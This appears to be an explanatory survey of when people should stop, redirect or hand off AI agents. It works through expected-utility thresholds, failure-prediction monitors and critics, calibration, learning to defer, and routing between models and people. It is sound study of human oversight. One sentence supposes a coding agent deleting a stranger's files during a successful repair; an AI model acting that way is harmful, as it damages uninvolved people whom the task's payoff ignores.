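# When a person should stop or redirect an AI agent: expected utility as the criterion

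## The decision and the quantities in it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps. It reads its instructions, takes an action such as clicking a button or running a command, reads the result, and acts again. Between any two steps, the person who set the task can stop the run, correct its course, answer a question, finish the job by hand, or leave the agent alone. One proposal is that a person should step in when doing so has higher expected utility than letting the agent continue.

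Two tasks will serve as examples. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had an agent plan a trip and book hotels, flights, taxis and restaurants. They note that long tasks of this sort often run to 30 steps and take 10 to 30 minutes. Such an agent works from screenshots. For example, it types a destination into a booking site, then looks at what the site shows next. In the second task, described in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), Anthropic's language model Claude worked on a bug in astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Claude took 56 actions, each with a written thought, a tool call and a reply from the environment. It struggled for a long stretch in the middle but eventually fixed the bug.

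### Trajectories, prefixes and policies

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of an agent's observations and actions on one task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) writes it as (s0, a1, o1, …, aT, oT), where s0 is the starting situation, each a is an action, each o is the observation that follows it, and T is the last step. A *prefix*, h_t, is the part of the trajectory up to and including step t, written h when the step number does not matter. Whoever decides whether to intervene can use only the prefix. For example, someone who checked the astropy run halfway through could have seen that the agent was struggling, but not that it would find the fix.

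A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every prefix. Any supervised run involves two policies. The agent's policy determines its next click or command, for example "once the search page loads, type the city." The overseer's policy determines whether the overseer intervenes or leaves the agent alone, for example "let the agent continue booking unless the total exceeds the budget."

The *continuation* is what happens after a prefix if the agent carries on and nobody intervenes. The same prefix can lead to success on one run and failure on another, because a booking site may time out, someone else may book the last room, or the model may choose a different next action.

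An *intervention* is any step that changes the continuation. Stopping ends the run with the work as it stands. Redirecting leaves the same agent in charge but gives it a correction. For example, a person might tell the coding agent to leave the test file alone and look at the matrix code. The effect of a correction depends heavily on how the agent responds to it. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* that a correction can rescue a failing run and can also derail one that was going well.

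Asking and handing over differ in who continues the task afterwards. When the trip agent asks whether a morning flight matters more than a cheap one, it gets an answer and goes on booking. Lin and colleagues call this clarification. In a *handoff*, a person or another system finishes the task. Lin and colleagues also count gating as an intervention. Gating means withholding a class of actions before the agent reaches them, so a trip agent might be allowed to compare rooms but not to pay for one.

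### The payoffs

*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, with costs taken off. *Expected utility* is the average of that number over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. All the worked examples use the same payoffs:

| Event | Utility |
|---|---|
| The task succeeds | +1 |
| The task fails | −1 |
| Someone stops the run and the task goes undone | 0 |
| A handoff takes place | −0.05, on top of the outcome |
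| The agent or its helper takes a step | 0 |

The numbers come from *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which ran agents through ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Only the last row differs from the paper, which uses a penalty of 0.01 per step.

Suppose that an agent at some prefix will fail with probability p if it continues. It then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and continuing is worth

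(1 − p) × (+1) + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p.

A trip agent that botches the booking with probability p is worth 1 − 2p. That is 0.8 at p = 0.1, zero at p = 0.5 (the same as giving up), and −0.8 at p = 0.9. A helper who takes over and fails with probability q is worth 1 − 2q − 0.05, or 0.95 − 2q.

Leaving out the penalty for each step simplifies the arithmetic but changes the result noticeably. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, agents that ran without intervention failed on 76% of 300 tasks. The formula gives 1 − 2 × 0.76 = −0.52, but the average utility in the experiment was −0.719. The whole difference comes from the penalty for an average of nearly 20 steps.

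The values of plus and minus one are also a choice. Zhang and colleagues made them symmetric so that a rule could not score well by handing over everything. For two sets of reasoning questions, they reduced the penalty for a wrong answer to 0.5, which makes continuing worth 1 − 1.5p. If p = 0.6, continuing is worth −0.2 under the table above, so it is better to stop the agent. With the milder penalty, continuing is worth +0.1, so it is better to let the agent run, even though it is no more reliable. Someone who disputes a decision to intervene may therefore be disputing the penalty for failure rather than its probability.

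The value of zero for quitting counts only what happens after the prefix. If the trip agent has already bought a non-refundable flight, that money is lost whatever the agent does next, so it doesn't affect the comparison. But a half-booked trip may still be worse than no trip, because there may be a hotel to cancel and a taxi on its way to the airport with no one to pick up. In that case, zero overstates the value of quitting.

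### The value of an action at a prefix

Q_a(h) is the expected utility of taking action a at prefix h and then following a stated policy until the task ends. The expectation is over everything the prefix leaves undetermined, including the agent's later choices. If the agent runs to the end without further oversight, Q_continue(h) = 1 − 2p. Quitting gives Q_quit(h) = 0, and handing off to someone who finishes the job gives Q_handoff(h) = 0.95 − 2q.

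The policy has to be stated because the value of continuing depends on what the overseer will do later. Suppose the coding agent has reached a prefix from which it will fail with probability 0.6. If "continue" means that nobody looks again, continuing is worth −0.2, and stopping is better. Suppose instead that the next step runs a test which shows for certain whether the repair will work, and that the overseer will stop the run on a bad result. Continuing then ends in success 40% of the time and in stopping the other 60%, so it is worth 0.4 and is better than stopping now. The agent, the prefix and the overseer's first move are the same in both cases.

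Zhang and colleagues' experiments contain both versions. To collect data, they let the agent run from a prefix to the end of the episode. In the live test, their controller (the program that picks between continuing, handing off and quitting) chose again after every step the agent took. They state that the values in their data are for *committing* to an action at h. A controller that can choose again one step later faces a somewhat different decision from the one it was trained on.

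Interventions need to be specified with the same care, because their value can differ greatly depending on who finishes the task. In ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues hand the episode to an expert planner and the original agent never resumes. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science tasks, the helper carries out three steps from a known correct solution and then returns control to the agent. They call both of these handoffs, but only the ALFWorld version is one in the stricter sense that the helper finishes the task. A helper who finishes the code repair and fails 10% of the time is worth 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75. If the same helper, at the same cost, makes one good edit and returns the work to an agent that then fails 30% of the time, the value is 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35. After a redirection, the agent chooses every later action itself, and Vasudev and colleagues found that the agent's response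 to correction affected the outcome more than the accuracy of the failure predictions did.

Lin and colleagues compare the problem of when to stop or redirect an agent to a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting when the true situation is hidden. Work on these models generally assumes that the decision-maker knows how each action changes the world and how observations arise, and can calculate values from that knowledge. Nobody knows these things for an agent built on a language model, so p, q, Q_a(h) and everything that depends on them have to be estimated.

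### What the person brings

A person can help an agent's run in three ways, which are easy to confuse because the same person often does all three in one sitting.

One way a person can help the agent is by supplying information. The traveller knows that she would pay more to avoid a layover, but the agent does not. It may be good at booking flights, and once she tells it her preference, it is less likely to fail and carries on. This only works if the person has the information the agent needs. Lin and colleagues point out that a question helps when the request is ambiguous, but asking users for things they may not know takes up their attention without informing the agent.

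A person can also be better at the job than the agent. If an experienced programmer takes over the astropy repair, she contributes skill, so the relevant comparison is between her failure probability q and the agent's p. Research on *learning to defer*, in which a model learns to pass some cases to an expert, uses the same comparison. In Lin and colleagues' account, the model should pass a case on when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's plus the cost of asking. These aren't necessarily the cases where the model is least sure, because the expert may find those hard too.

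The better performer can be another AI model. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, as the helper for much smaller agents. It succeeded on 40% of the 300 tasks when it took over all of them, compared with 24% for the agents alone. If we again leave out step costs, a handoff was worth −0.25 on average and continuing was worth −0.52. Giving up at once would have been better than either, even though the helper clearly outperformed the agents.

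The remaining role is to hold the authority to stop the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can show its user a permission prompt before it runs a command. The user who clicks "approve" may know nothing that Claude doesn't and may be a worse programmer, but she gives consent. Anthropic has recently moved toward asking for consent less often. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that a mode that lets Claude work longer without interruption is the standard setting on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The law also treats the authority to stop a system as separate from expertise. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it and override its output.

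Authority is not a term in Q_a(h). It determines which actions are on the list and who may choose among them. Even if the calculation favours letting the agent pay for the hotel, the owner of the credit card can refuse. In practice, the user often provides both information and permission during a pause. Of the nine existing agent systems that Zhou and colleagues tried, those that paused for the user did so because they could not proceed without a login or payment details. A user who types in a password gives the agent both information and permission.

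### Whose utility

The worked examples count the utility of the person who set the task. They account for the helper's time only through the 0.05, which is reasonable if the helper is an idle colleague but far too low if she is a surgeon between operations.

Several other measures appear in the literature. Zhou and colleagues measure the total time a task takes, including the time for the user to check the work, find the error and correct it, and for the agent to redo the steps. Anthropic, arguing for its new default, reports that Team and Enterprise customers on auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (packages of code changes). Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and an employer wants more pull requests at least as much as the programmer does.

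Effects on other people count only if whoever sets the payoffs includes them. If a coding agent deletes a stranger's files while making a successful repair, the payoff in the table above is still +1. The person with the authority to stop the agent may also be someone other than the person whose utility is being calculated, as when a company's security team stops an employee's agent. The team and the employee could then agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to intervene.

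### Four positions on when to step in

A *failure-triggered rule* intervenes when the failure score, an estimate of the probability that the agent fails if it continues, passes a threshold. *Learn then Bet* (2026) takes this approach, using a monitor that learns from complete trajectories but receives only the prefix when it runs. Zhang and colleagues would instead intervene when the *expected gain* is positive, meaning that Q for the intervention exceeds Q for continuing. On the *value of information* view, which Lin and colleagues connect to work by Ronald Howard in 1966, the agent should ask a person when the answer would improve the coming decision enough to outweigh the burden of asking. Zhou and colleagues schedule *checkpoints* in advance, where a person confirms the work so far, and space them to minimize the expected time for the whole task.

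## Stepping in when failure looks likely

A failure-triggered rule needs a failure score and a threshold. Its main practical advantage is that the data for the score already exist. The log of a finished task contains every prefix of the run, and once someone has checked the result, developers can label each prefix by how the run ended and train a predictor on them. Such logs are plentiful. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses two public collections of coding runs, with 80,036 and 67,074 trajectories. A rule that compares the agent with a helper also requires knowing what the helper would have achieved from the same prefix, which the log of an unassisted run doesn't contain.

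A single number is also easy to audit. If a monitor gave 1,000 prefixes a score of 0.3 last month, about 300 of those runs should have failed, and anyone can count the failures. This check only works for runs that nobody interrupted, so a company that always intervenes above 0.3 can't check those higher scores unless it lets a few of the runs continue.

The rule also has a theoretical justification. Under certain conditions, stepping in when the probability of failure passes a threshold is the best possible rule, and knowing more about the prefix would not improve it.

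### Horvitz's threshold

The basic calculation is older than language-model agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that ran on top of Outlook's email and calendar. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability p that she wanted to schedule something. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, or do nothing.

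Write A for acting, G for the user having the goal of scheduling, and ¬ for "not." There are four possible outcomes, each with its own utility:

| | Help is wanted | Help is not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| The program acts | u(A, G) | u(A, ¬G) |
| The program does nothing | u(¬A, G) | u(¬A, ¬G) |

The expected utility of acting is

p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, ¬G),

and the expected utility of doing nothing is

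p × u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A, ¬G).

Plotted against p, each of these is a straight line. Let L = u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G) be the loss from helping when nobody wants help, and let B = u(A, G) − u(¬A, G) be the benefit of helping when somebody does. If both are positive, the lines cross at

p* = L / (L + B),

and acting is better whenever p is above p*.

Suppose wanted help is worth 1, missing a chance to help 0.4, correctly staying out of the way 0.9, and an unwanted calendar window 0.5. Then L = 0.4, B = 0.6 and p* = 0.4. If the user is concentrating hard on something else, an unwanted window might be worth 0, which would raise L to 0.9 and the threshold to 0.6. Horvitz makes the same point about attention, and adds that a user in a hurry loses more when help doesn't appear, which lowers the threshold.

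LookOut let its users enter their own utilities or set the threshold directly. Horvitz notes that people who choose a threshold by feel are still judging benefits and drawbacks, even if they never write the utilities down.

### The threshold for a handoff

To apply this to an agent, let G mean that the agent would fail if it continued, and let A mean handing the task over. With the usual payoffs, continuing is worth −1 when G is true and +1 when it is false. Suppose that the helper fails with the same probability q at every prefix, whether or not the agent would have failed there, and that a handoff costs c. A handoff is then worth 1 − 2q − c in both columns of the table, so its line is flat. This gives L = 2q + c and B = 2 − 2q − c, which add up to 2, and therefore

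p* = q + c/2.

The threshold is one minus the helper's success rate, plus c/2. With c = 0.05, a helper who succeeds 90% of the time should take over when the agent's failure probability, p, is above 0.125. A helper who always succeeds should take over above 0.025, or a 1 in 40 chance of failure. This threshold is so low because c = 0.05 gives the helper's time very little weight. With c = 0.5 per handoff, the 90% helper should wait until p passes 0.35.

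The threshold also depends on the penalty for failure. With the milder penalty of 0.5, a helper who is always right, and a handoff that reduces utility by 0.1, Zhang and colleagues put the threshold at a failure probability p of 1/15. At that point, letting the agent continue (1 − 1.5p) and handing off (0.9) have equal expected utility.

The overseer can also quit, which is worth zero. With c = 0.05, calling a helper who fails less than 47.5% of the time is always better than quitting, so the overseer never needs to quit. A helper who fails more often than that is never worth calling, and the overseer should stop the agent and quit once p passes 0.5. In both cases the best rule is a single threshold on p.

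For corrections, Vasudev and colleagues use two rates: r, the share of failing runs that a correction rescues, and d, the share of successful runs that it ruins. If intervening has no cost, a correction is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above d/(r + d). (With a cost c, the threshold is (d + c/2)/(r + d), which reduces to the handoff formula when d = q and r = 1 − q.) In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56% for an agent built on the model Qwen-3-8B, so the threshold was about 82%. The agent failed on about 89% of tasks without help, slightly above the threshold, so corrections should help on balance. On the full set of 202 tasks, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points.

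Vasudev and colleagues used this formula to decide whether to deploy a critic at all, with p as the failure rate over a whole benchmark. The formula applies to a single prefix only if r and d are the same at every prefix.

The handoff formula relies on the same kind of assumption. In general, a handoff beats continuing when p(h) > q(h) + c/2, where both probabilities depend on the prefix h. A fixed threshold works if q is constant. A rule based on the score can also work if q varies, as long as the score determines q. Suppose tasks that are hard for the agent are also hard for the helper, with q = p². If c = 0.05, it is best to continue when p is below about 0.03, hand over when p is between about 0.03 and 0.69, and quit when p is higher. The overseer then needs two thresholds instead of one, but still only needs to know p.

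The argument fails when q differs between prefixes with the same score. Two runs of the trip agent might both have p = 0.8. In one, the agent can't operate a calendar widget that any person could use. In the other, it has already bought a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week. A person who takes over might fail with probability 0.1 in the first run and 0.9 in the second, so a handoff is worth 0.75 in the first and −0.85 in the second. The best response is to take over the first and quit the second, which is worth 0.375 on average. Someone who sees only the score has to treat both alike. Handing over both is worth −0.05 on average, so the best option is to quit both, which is worth zero. Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of prefix among their high-scoring ALFWorld runs.

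### Calibration

A threshold calculated from payoffs is only useful if the failure score is *calibrated*, meaning that among all prefixes with a score of p, a fraction p go on to fail. Suppose there are 100 prefixes with a score of 0.1, and the helper who succeeds 90% of the time is available. If 10 of the runs fail, continuing is worth 0.8 and a handoff is worth 0.75, so it is right to leave the agent alone. If 30 fail, continuing is worth only 0.4. The score is still below the threshold of 0.125, so nobody steps in, and each run loses an average of 0.35 compared with a handoff.

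Real scores can be much further off than this. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested agents built on five models on long research questions and had them state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, the average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. As a failure score, that is 23%, when 69% of the runs failed. The *expected calibration error*, the usual summary of such errors, groups predictions by confidence and averages the size of the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups. It was 0.46, the same as the gap between the two overall averages. Underconfident groups would have made the overall gap smaller than the calibration error, so the agents were overconfident at practically every level of confidence.

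Developers can often correct such errors afterwards. Vasudev and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw output by a single fitted number before converting it to a probability. This reduced their critic's calibration error from 0.355 to 0.150 on runs by the model GLM-4.7, but only from 0.133 to 0.129 on runs by MiniMax-M2.1.

Temperature scaling matters a lot to someone who calculates a threshold of 0.125 from the payoffs. It hardly matters to someone who finds a threshold by trying several on past runs, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. When Zhang and colleagues almost eliminated one score's calibration error and chose its thresholds again, the decisions lost exactly as much utility as before.

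A calibrated score can also be useless. As Lin and colleagues point out, a predictor that always gives the average failure rate is perfectly calibrated. If an agent fails on 76% of its tasks, a score of 0.76 at every prefix is calibrated, but a rule based on it must intervene either every time or never. A useful score also has to rank failing runs above successful ones. The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing run has a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

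### How failure scores are built

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the agent how confident it is. This works fairly well at the end of a run, where Li and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.85 for the confidence stated at the final step. Halfway through, none of the measures they tested had an average AUROC above 0.60. A monitor that flagged every run with confidence below 90% at that point would catch 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs would fail, compared with 62% of all runs.

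Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to agents changing their approach. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. It then combined the clues differently, found the right man, and finished at 95%. Stepping in at the low point would have interrupted a run that was about to succeed. Changes of approach were rarer on command-line tasks, where earlier actions leave files and settings behind. Stated confidence was more informative on those tasks, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point.

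Training can make an agent's stated confidence a better predictor of failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards a small model when its stated confidence at each step matches the outcome of the whole episode. In three text-based environments, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Most of the improvement came from recognizing at the first step which tasks the agent would fail. Telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task remained harder.

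Other scores use the probability a language model assigns to each word or word fragment it produces. Low probabilities may indicate that the model is uncertain. In Li and colleagues' tests, one such score, taken at the last step, had an AUROC from 0.48 to 0.85, depending on the model and the benchmark. Developers can also run the agent several times and measure how much the answers disagree, but that requires finished attempts, so it can't help someone decide whether to interrupt the first one.

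Multiplying the probabilities that each step succeeds can give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds, even when each step's probability is calibrated. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that both succeed if the same fair coin lands heads and both fail otherwise. A confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each step, and the product is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds.

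Multiplying also treats every failed step as fatal, but agents often repair their own mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs on computer and web tasks and built a model to predict whether the agent will recover from an error without help. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, avoid multiplication by feeding features of the whole trajectory into a simple model. Their method uses the entire run, so it is better suited to judging finished work than to deciding when to interrupt an agent.

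A third approach is to train a separate model, often called a critic, to predict failure from the log. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model on 7,636 steps, each labelled only with the final outcome of its run. The critic's AUROC was 0.936 on tasks outside its training data. A model 23 times larger, trained with the same settings, reached 0.905. The researchers attributed the lower score to a lack of variety in the training data. Even though the small critic predicted failure well, acting on its warnings often made agents do worse.

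If every step is labelled by the final outcome and the trip agent makes nine sensible choices before booking the wrong hotel, all nine count as signs of failure. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) addresses this by locating the first critical error that the agent never corrected, and counting the prefixes of the run that end before it as sound.

High AUROC figures for critics can also be misleading, because they are usually calculated across runs of different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two bug-fixing tasks from the Django web framework. An agent solved one in nine out of ten attempts and the other in one out of ten. A predictor that ignores the run and always gives a 0.1 chance of failure for the first task and 0.9 for the second has an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 runs, but does no better than chance within either task. When they compared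 only runs of the same task by the same agent, early predictors, including classifiers that read the model's internal activations, generally scored between 0.50 and 0.55. In their simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early helped only once this within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

A score that measures only the difficulty of the task can still be useful for handoffs. With a helper who fails 10% of the time, an overseer using the threshold of 0.125 leaves the easy Django task to the agent and gives the hard one to the helper, for an average utility of 0.775. But the overseer could make that choice before the agent starts, without any monitoring. If a monitor could correctly predict the outcome of every run, and the overseer called the helper only for the runs that would fail, the average would rise to 0.875.

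## Stepping in when it raises expected utility

A high chance of failure is a reason to step in only if stepping in leads to something better. The *expected gain* of an intervention i at a prefix h is

Q_i(h) − Q_continue(h),

where Q_i(h) already has the costs of the intervention taken off. Zhang and colleagues call the same quantity the advantage of the intervention.

If the overseer can only intervene in one particular way or let the agent continue, she should intervene if the gain in expected utility from doing so is positive and leave the agent alone if it is negative. The size of the gain, whether positive or negative, is how much expected utility she would lose by making the wrong choice.

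For a handoff under the usual payoffs, the gain is

(1 − 2q − c) − (1 − 2p) = 2(p − q) − c,

where p and q are again the failure probabilities of the agent and the helper, and c is the cost of the handoff. Since q can't be less than zero, the gain can't exceed 2p − c. This is what failure-triggered rules get right: an agent that almost never fails leaves very little for a helper to improve. But a high p only means that a large gain is possible.

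### Three cases

Suppose that a programmer has three agents running.

In case A, a coding agent has spent twenty steps editing the wrong module and has an 82% chance of failing if it continues. The programmer knows the code and would have a 90% chance of finishing the repair. In case B, another coding agent is just as likely to fail, but it has overwritten the only copy of the data file that reproduces the bug, so she would have a 20% chance of succeeding if she took over. In case C, the trip agent has reached the payment page and has a 30% chance of getting the dates or the baggage wrong. She would have a 95% chance of getting them right.

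| Case | Continue | Hand off | Quit | Gain from a handoff | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.64 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.39 | Hand off |
| B | −0.64 | −0.65 | 0 | −0.01 | Quit |
| C | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.45 | Hand off |

In cases A and B, which follow an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, the best actions again differ although the failure score is the same. A failure-triggered rule has the opposite problem in case C, where the agent is more likely to succeed than fail but she should still take over. Doing so reduces the risk of failure from 0.30 to 0.05, and the takeover itself subtracts little utility. A threshold low enough to hand over case C would also hand over case B. The best actions in the three cases are worth 1.60 in total. A rule that uses only the failure score can get at most 0.95, by handing over all three.

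Case B also shows why the sign of one gain isn't enough when there are three options. The gain from a handoff is −0.01, so someone who considered only handing off and continuing would let the agent run, which is worth −0.64, when quitting is worth zero. A positive gain can also mislead. If the programmer could rescue case B 25% of the time, a handoff would be worth −0.55, a gain of +0.09, but quitting would still be better. With three or more actions, the overseer has to compare every Q and take the action with the largest. She can compare the gains of all the actions instead, because each gain subtracts the same Q_continue(h).

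The gain also depends on which intervention she has in mind. For a correction that rescues a share r of failing runs and ruins a share d of successful ones, it is

2[p × r − (1 − p) × d] − c.

With the rates from Vasudev and colleagues' pilot (r = 0.12, d = 0.56), a correction in case A would gain almost exactly nothing, even if making it took no time or effort, whereas taking over gains 1.39. In case C, a correction would lose about 0.71, because most of the runs it affected would have been fine without it.

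### Learning to defer

Researchers studying classifiers arrived at the same comparison from a simpler problem, in which a program sees one input and either answers or passes it on. The older version, called the reject option, goes back to Chow's 1970 work. Passing a case on carries a fixed penalty c, so the classifier should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. This failure-triggered rule doesn't account for who receives the rejected cases or how well they handle them.

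Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write down a loss for the classifier and the expert together:

L = E[ l(x, y, ŷ) × 1(answer) + l_exp(x, y, m) × 1(defer) ].

Here x is the input, y the correct answer, ŷ the classifier's answer and m the expert's. The symbol 1(answer) equals 1 if the classifier answers and 0 if it defers, and 1(defer) is the reverse. If both losses simply count errors, the best rule is to defer when

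max_y P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x),

that is, when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. In the language of handoffs, p is at least as large as q. Replacing l_exp with a constant gives the reject option again.

The cost of deferring can include a charge for the expert's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets this cost at α times the expert's error plus a fixed β. With α = 1, β = 0.025 and a cost of 1 for the classifier's own errors, the rule is to defer when p exceeds q + 0.025, which is the same as the condition for a handoff with c = 0.05.

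The condition uses the probability that the expert is right *given x*, the information available to the program. A radiologist may know a patient's history when the classifier has only the X-ray. Knowing the history makes her more accurate, but the rule has to predict where that knowledge will help without access to it. An overseer has the same difficulty with q(h), because she has to judge how well a helper would do from this prefix before the helper has looked at it.

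*Act or Escalate?* (2026) models escalation without including the expert's accuracy. An agent either acts on its own prediction, which has a cost if the prediction is wrong, or escalates to a human, which has a labour cost. If an error costs 2 and the labour costs 0.05, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2.5%. It would therefore escalate cases A, B and C, wasting the labour in case B. To apply this rule, the agent must first estimate its chance of being wrong, but the language models in the paper's experiments judged their own accuracy poorly. Their willingness to escalate also varied substantially, even within one model family.

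Mozannar and Sontag go further and train the classifier and the deferral rule together. Suppose the cases fall into two groups and the expert is perfect on one of them. A simple classifier that learns from all the cases may fit neither group well. It would do better to concentrate on the group where the expert makes mistakes and leave the rest to her. In 200 simulated trials of this kind, joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points. On photographs labeled by real annotators, the difference was smaller: joint training scored 96.3% and separate training 95.1%. The separately trained system did no better than a typical annotator working alone, who scored 95.2%.

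A company that buys a finished coding agent can't retrain it to complement the company's programmers, so it can only choose when they take over. A developer who knows who will take over from the agent has more options, and could accept an agent that is very bad at tasks that person does easily.

An average can hide bias against one group, as one of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments shows. A classifier flagged hateful or offensive tweets and could defer to a simulated expert. They measured bias as the difference in false-alarm rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The difference was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the expert, but it rose to 0.449 when the system decided whether to defer by comparing their confidence levels. Anyone who wants the overseer to avoid this has to include the bias in the payoffs, because a utility that counts every error the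 same ignores who is affected.

### Routing between models and people

*Routing* means choosing which of several responders acts next. Suppose the programmer can also call a stronger model at a cost of 0.01. It would succeed 70% of the time in case A, 20% in case B and 90% in case C.

| Case | Agent continues | Quit | Stronger model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.64 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
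| B | −0.64 | 0 | −0.61 | −0.65 |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The best actions are the same as before, but the programmer now adds much less in case C, where she is 0.45 better than the agent but only 0.06 better than the stronger model. If interrupting her reduced utility by 0.20 rather than 0.05, taking over would be worth 0.70 in case C, and the stronger model should get the task. She should still take over in case A, which would be worth 0.60 against 0.39.

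Some systems try responders in order from cheapest to most expensive. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a question-answering system of this kind. A cheap model answers if it is confident enough, a larger model takes over if it isn't, and the system abstains and passes the question to a human expert when its uncertainty is too high. The objective includes terms for wrong answers, computing costs and abstentions. It penalizes each question passed to the expert, whether or not the expert is likely to know the answer, so its treatment of these referrals resembles the reject option.

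Most research on routing between models leaves people out and treats each request separately. In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) define the utility of sending a query to a model as its accuracy minus λ times its cost, where λ is how much the user minds paying. Routers usually predict accuracy and cost separately, then pick the model with the best combination. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis instead train the router to minimize *regret*, the utility lost by not choosing the best available model.

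Some prediction errors do little harm. If two models are worth 0.80 and 0.78 on a query, choosing the worse one loses only 0.02, but if they are worth 0.90 and 0.10, it loses 0.80. Training a router on regret gives more weight to the second kind of query, while training it to predict accuracy does not distinguish between the two.

Tsiourvas and colleagues tested this on SPROUT, a collection of 44,241 prompts with answers from 13 models. They simulated an ordinary company log by keeping one model's answer to each prompt. With λ = 0, the usual approach scored 66.9, regret training scored 85.0, and a router with access to all the answers scored 86.0. Much of the improvement came from correcting for how the log had matched prompts to models, since a simpler method that made this correction without regret training scored 83.3. With λ = 500, the usual approach scored 54.1, the simpler method 63.2,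 and regret training 65.5. Regret training itself therefore added about two points in both cases.

### Choosing in the middle of a task

A router that chooses a model before the work starts must rely on the request alone, which may not show how hard the job is. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Router*, give the example of two similar bug reports, with one bug caused by a typo and the other requiring changes to several modules. Their router lets a cheap model work for a few turns, then uses that work to decide whether to let it continue or switch to a more expensive model.

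Suppose that half the bugs with a certain description are typos and half need a large rewrite, and that a fix is worth 1 and a failure −1. The cheap model fixes 90% of the typos and 10% of the others. The expensive model fixes 90% of the typos and 70% of the others, but calling it costs 0.30. With only the description to go on, every bug should go to the expensive model, which is worth 0.30 per bug on average, compared with zero for the cheap one. If a person can tell from the first few turns which kind of bug it is, they can leave the typos with the cheap model, which averages 0.80 on them, and send the rewrites to the expensive model, which averages 0.10. This raises the overall average to 0.45.

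Son and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the router makes the best possible choice from what it sees, its expected utility with the prefix is never lower than with the request alone, and it is strictly higher if the prefix sometimes changes which model is better. The theorem leaves out the cost of getting the prefix. In the example, half the runs use the cheap model for some turns and then switch anyway. If those turns cost more than 0.30 per run, calling the expensive model at once would be better.

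After the turns have happened, their cost no longer matters. Son and colleagues write the rule as: continue if

r1(prefix) − λ(c1 − Kc) ≥ r2(request) − λc2,

where r1 and r2 are the two models' estimated chances of success, c1 and c2 the costs of complete runs, K the number of turns so far and c the cost of each. If a full run by the cheap model costs 50 cents and it has already used 20, only the other 30 count against continuing.

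The rule compares two responders, but Son and colleagues tested a simpler version. They treated the expensive model's chance of success as an unknown constant, so the decision to switch depended only on whether the cheap model's chance fell below a threshold. This is in effect a failure-triggered rule that reads the prefix. It still worked well on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model and Gemini 3 Pro as the expensive one, reading three turns raised a measure of cost-effectiveness by 15.3 percentage points, to 0.78. A score of 1 would mean matching the expensive model's success rate at the cheap model's cost.

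At some thresholds, the pair fixed more bugs than the expensive model alone, because the cheap model can fix some that the expensive one can't. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect when GPT-5.4 could take over from smaller agents. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of the tasks, and the success rate was 45%, compared with 40% when GPT-5.4 took over every task. A failure-triggered controller handed over 48%, and the success rate was 37%. Taking a task away from an agent that would have finished it can be a loss even when the helper is much stronger overall.

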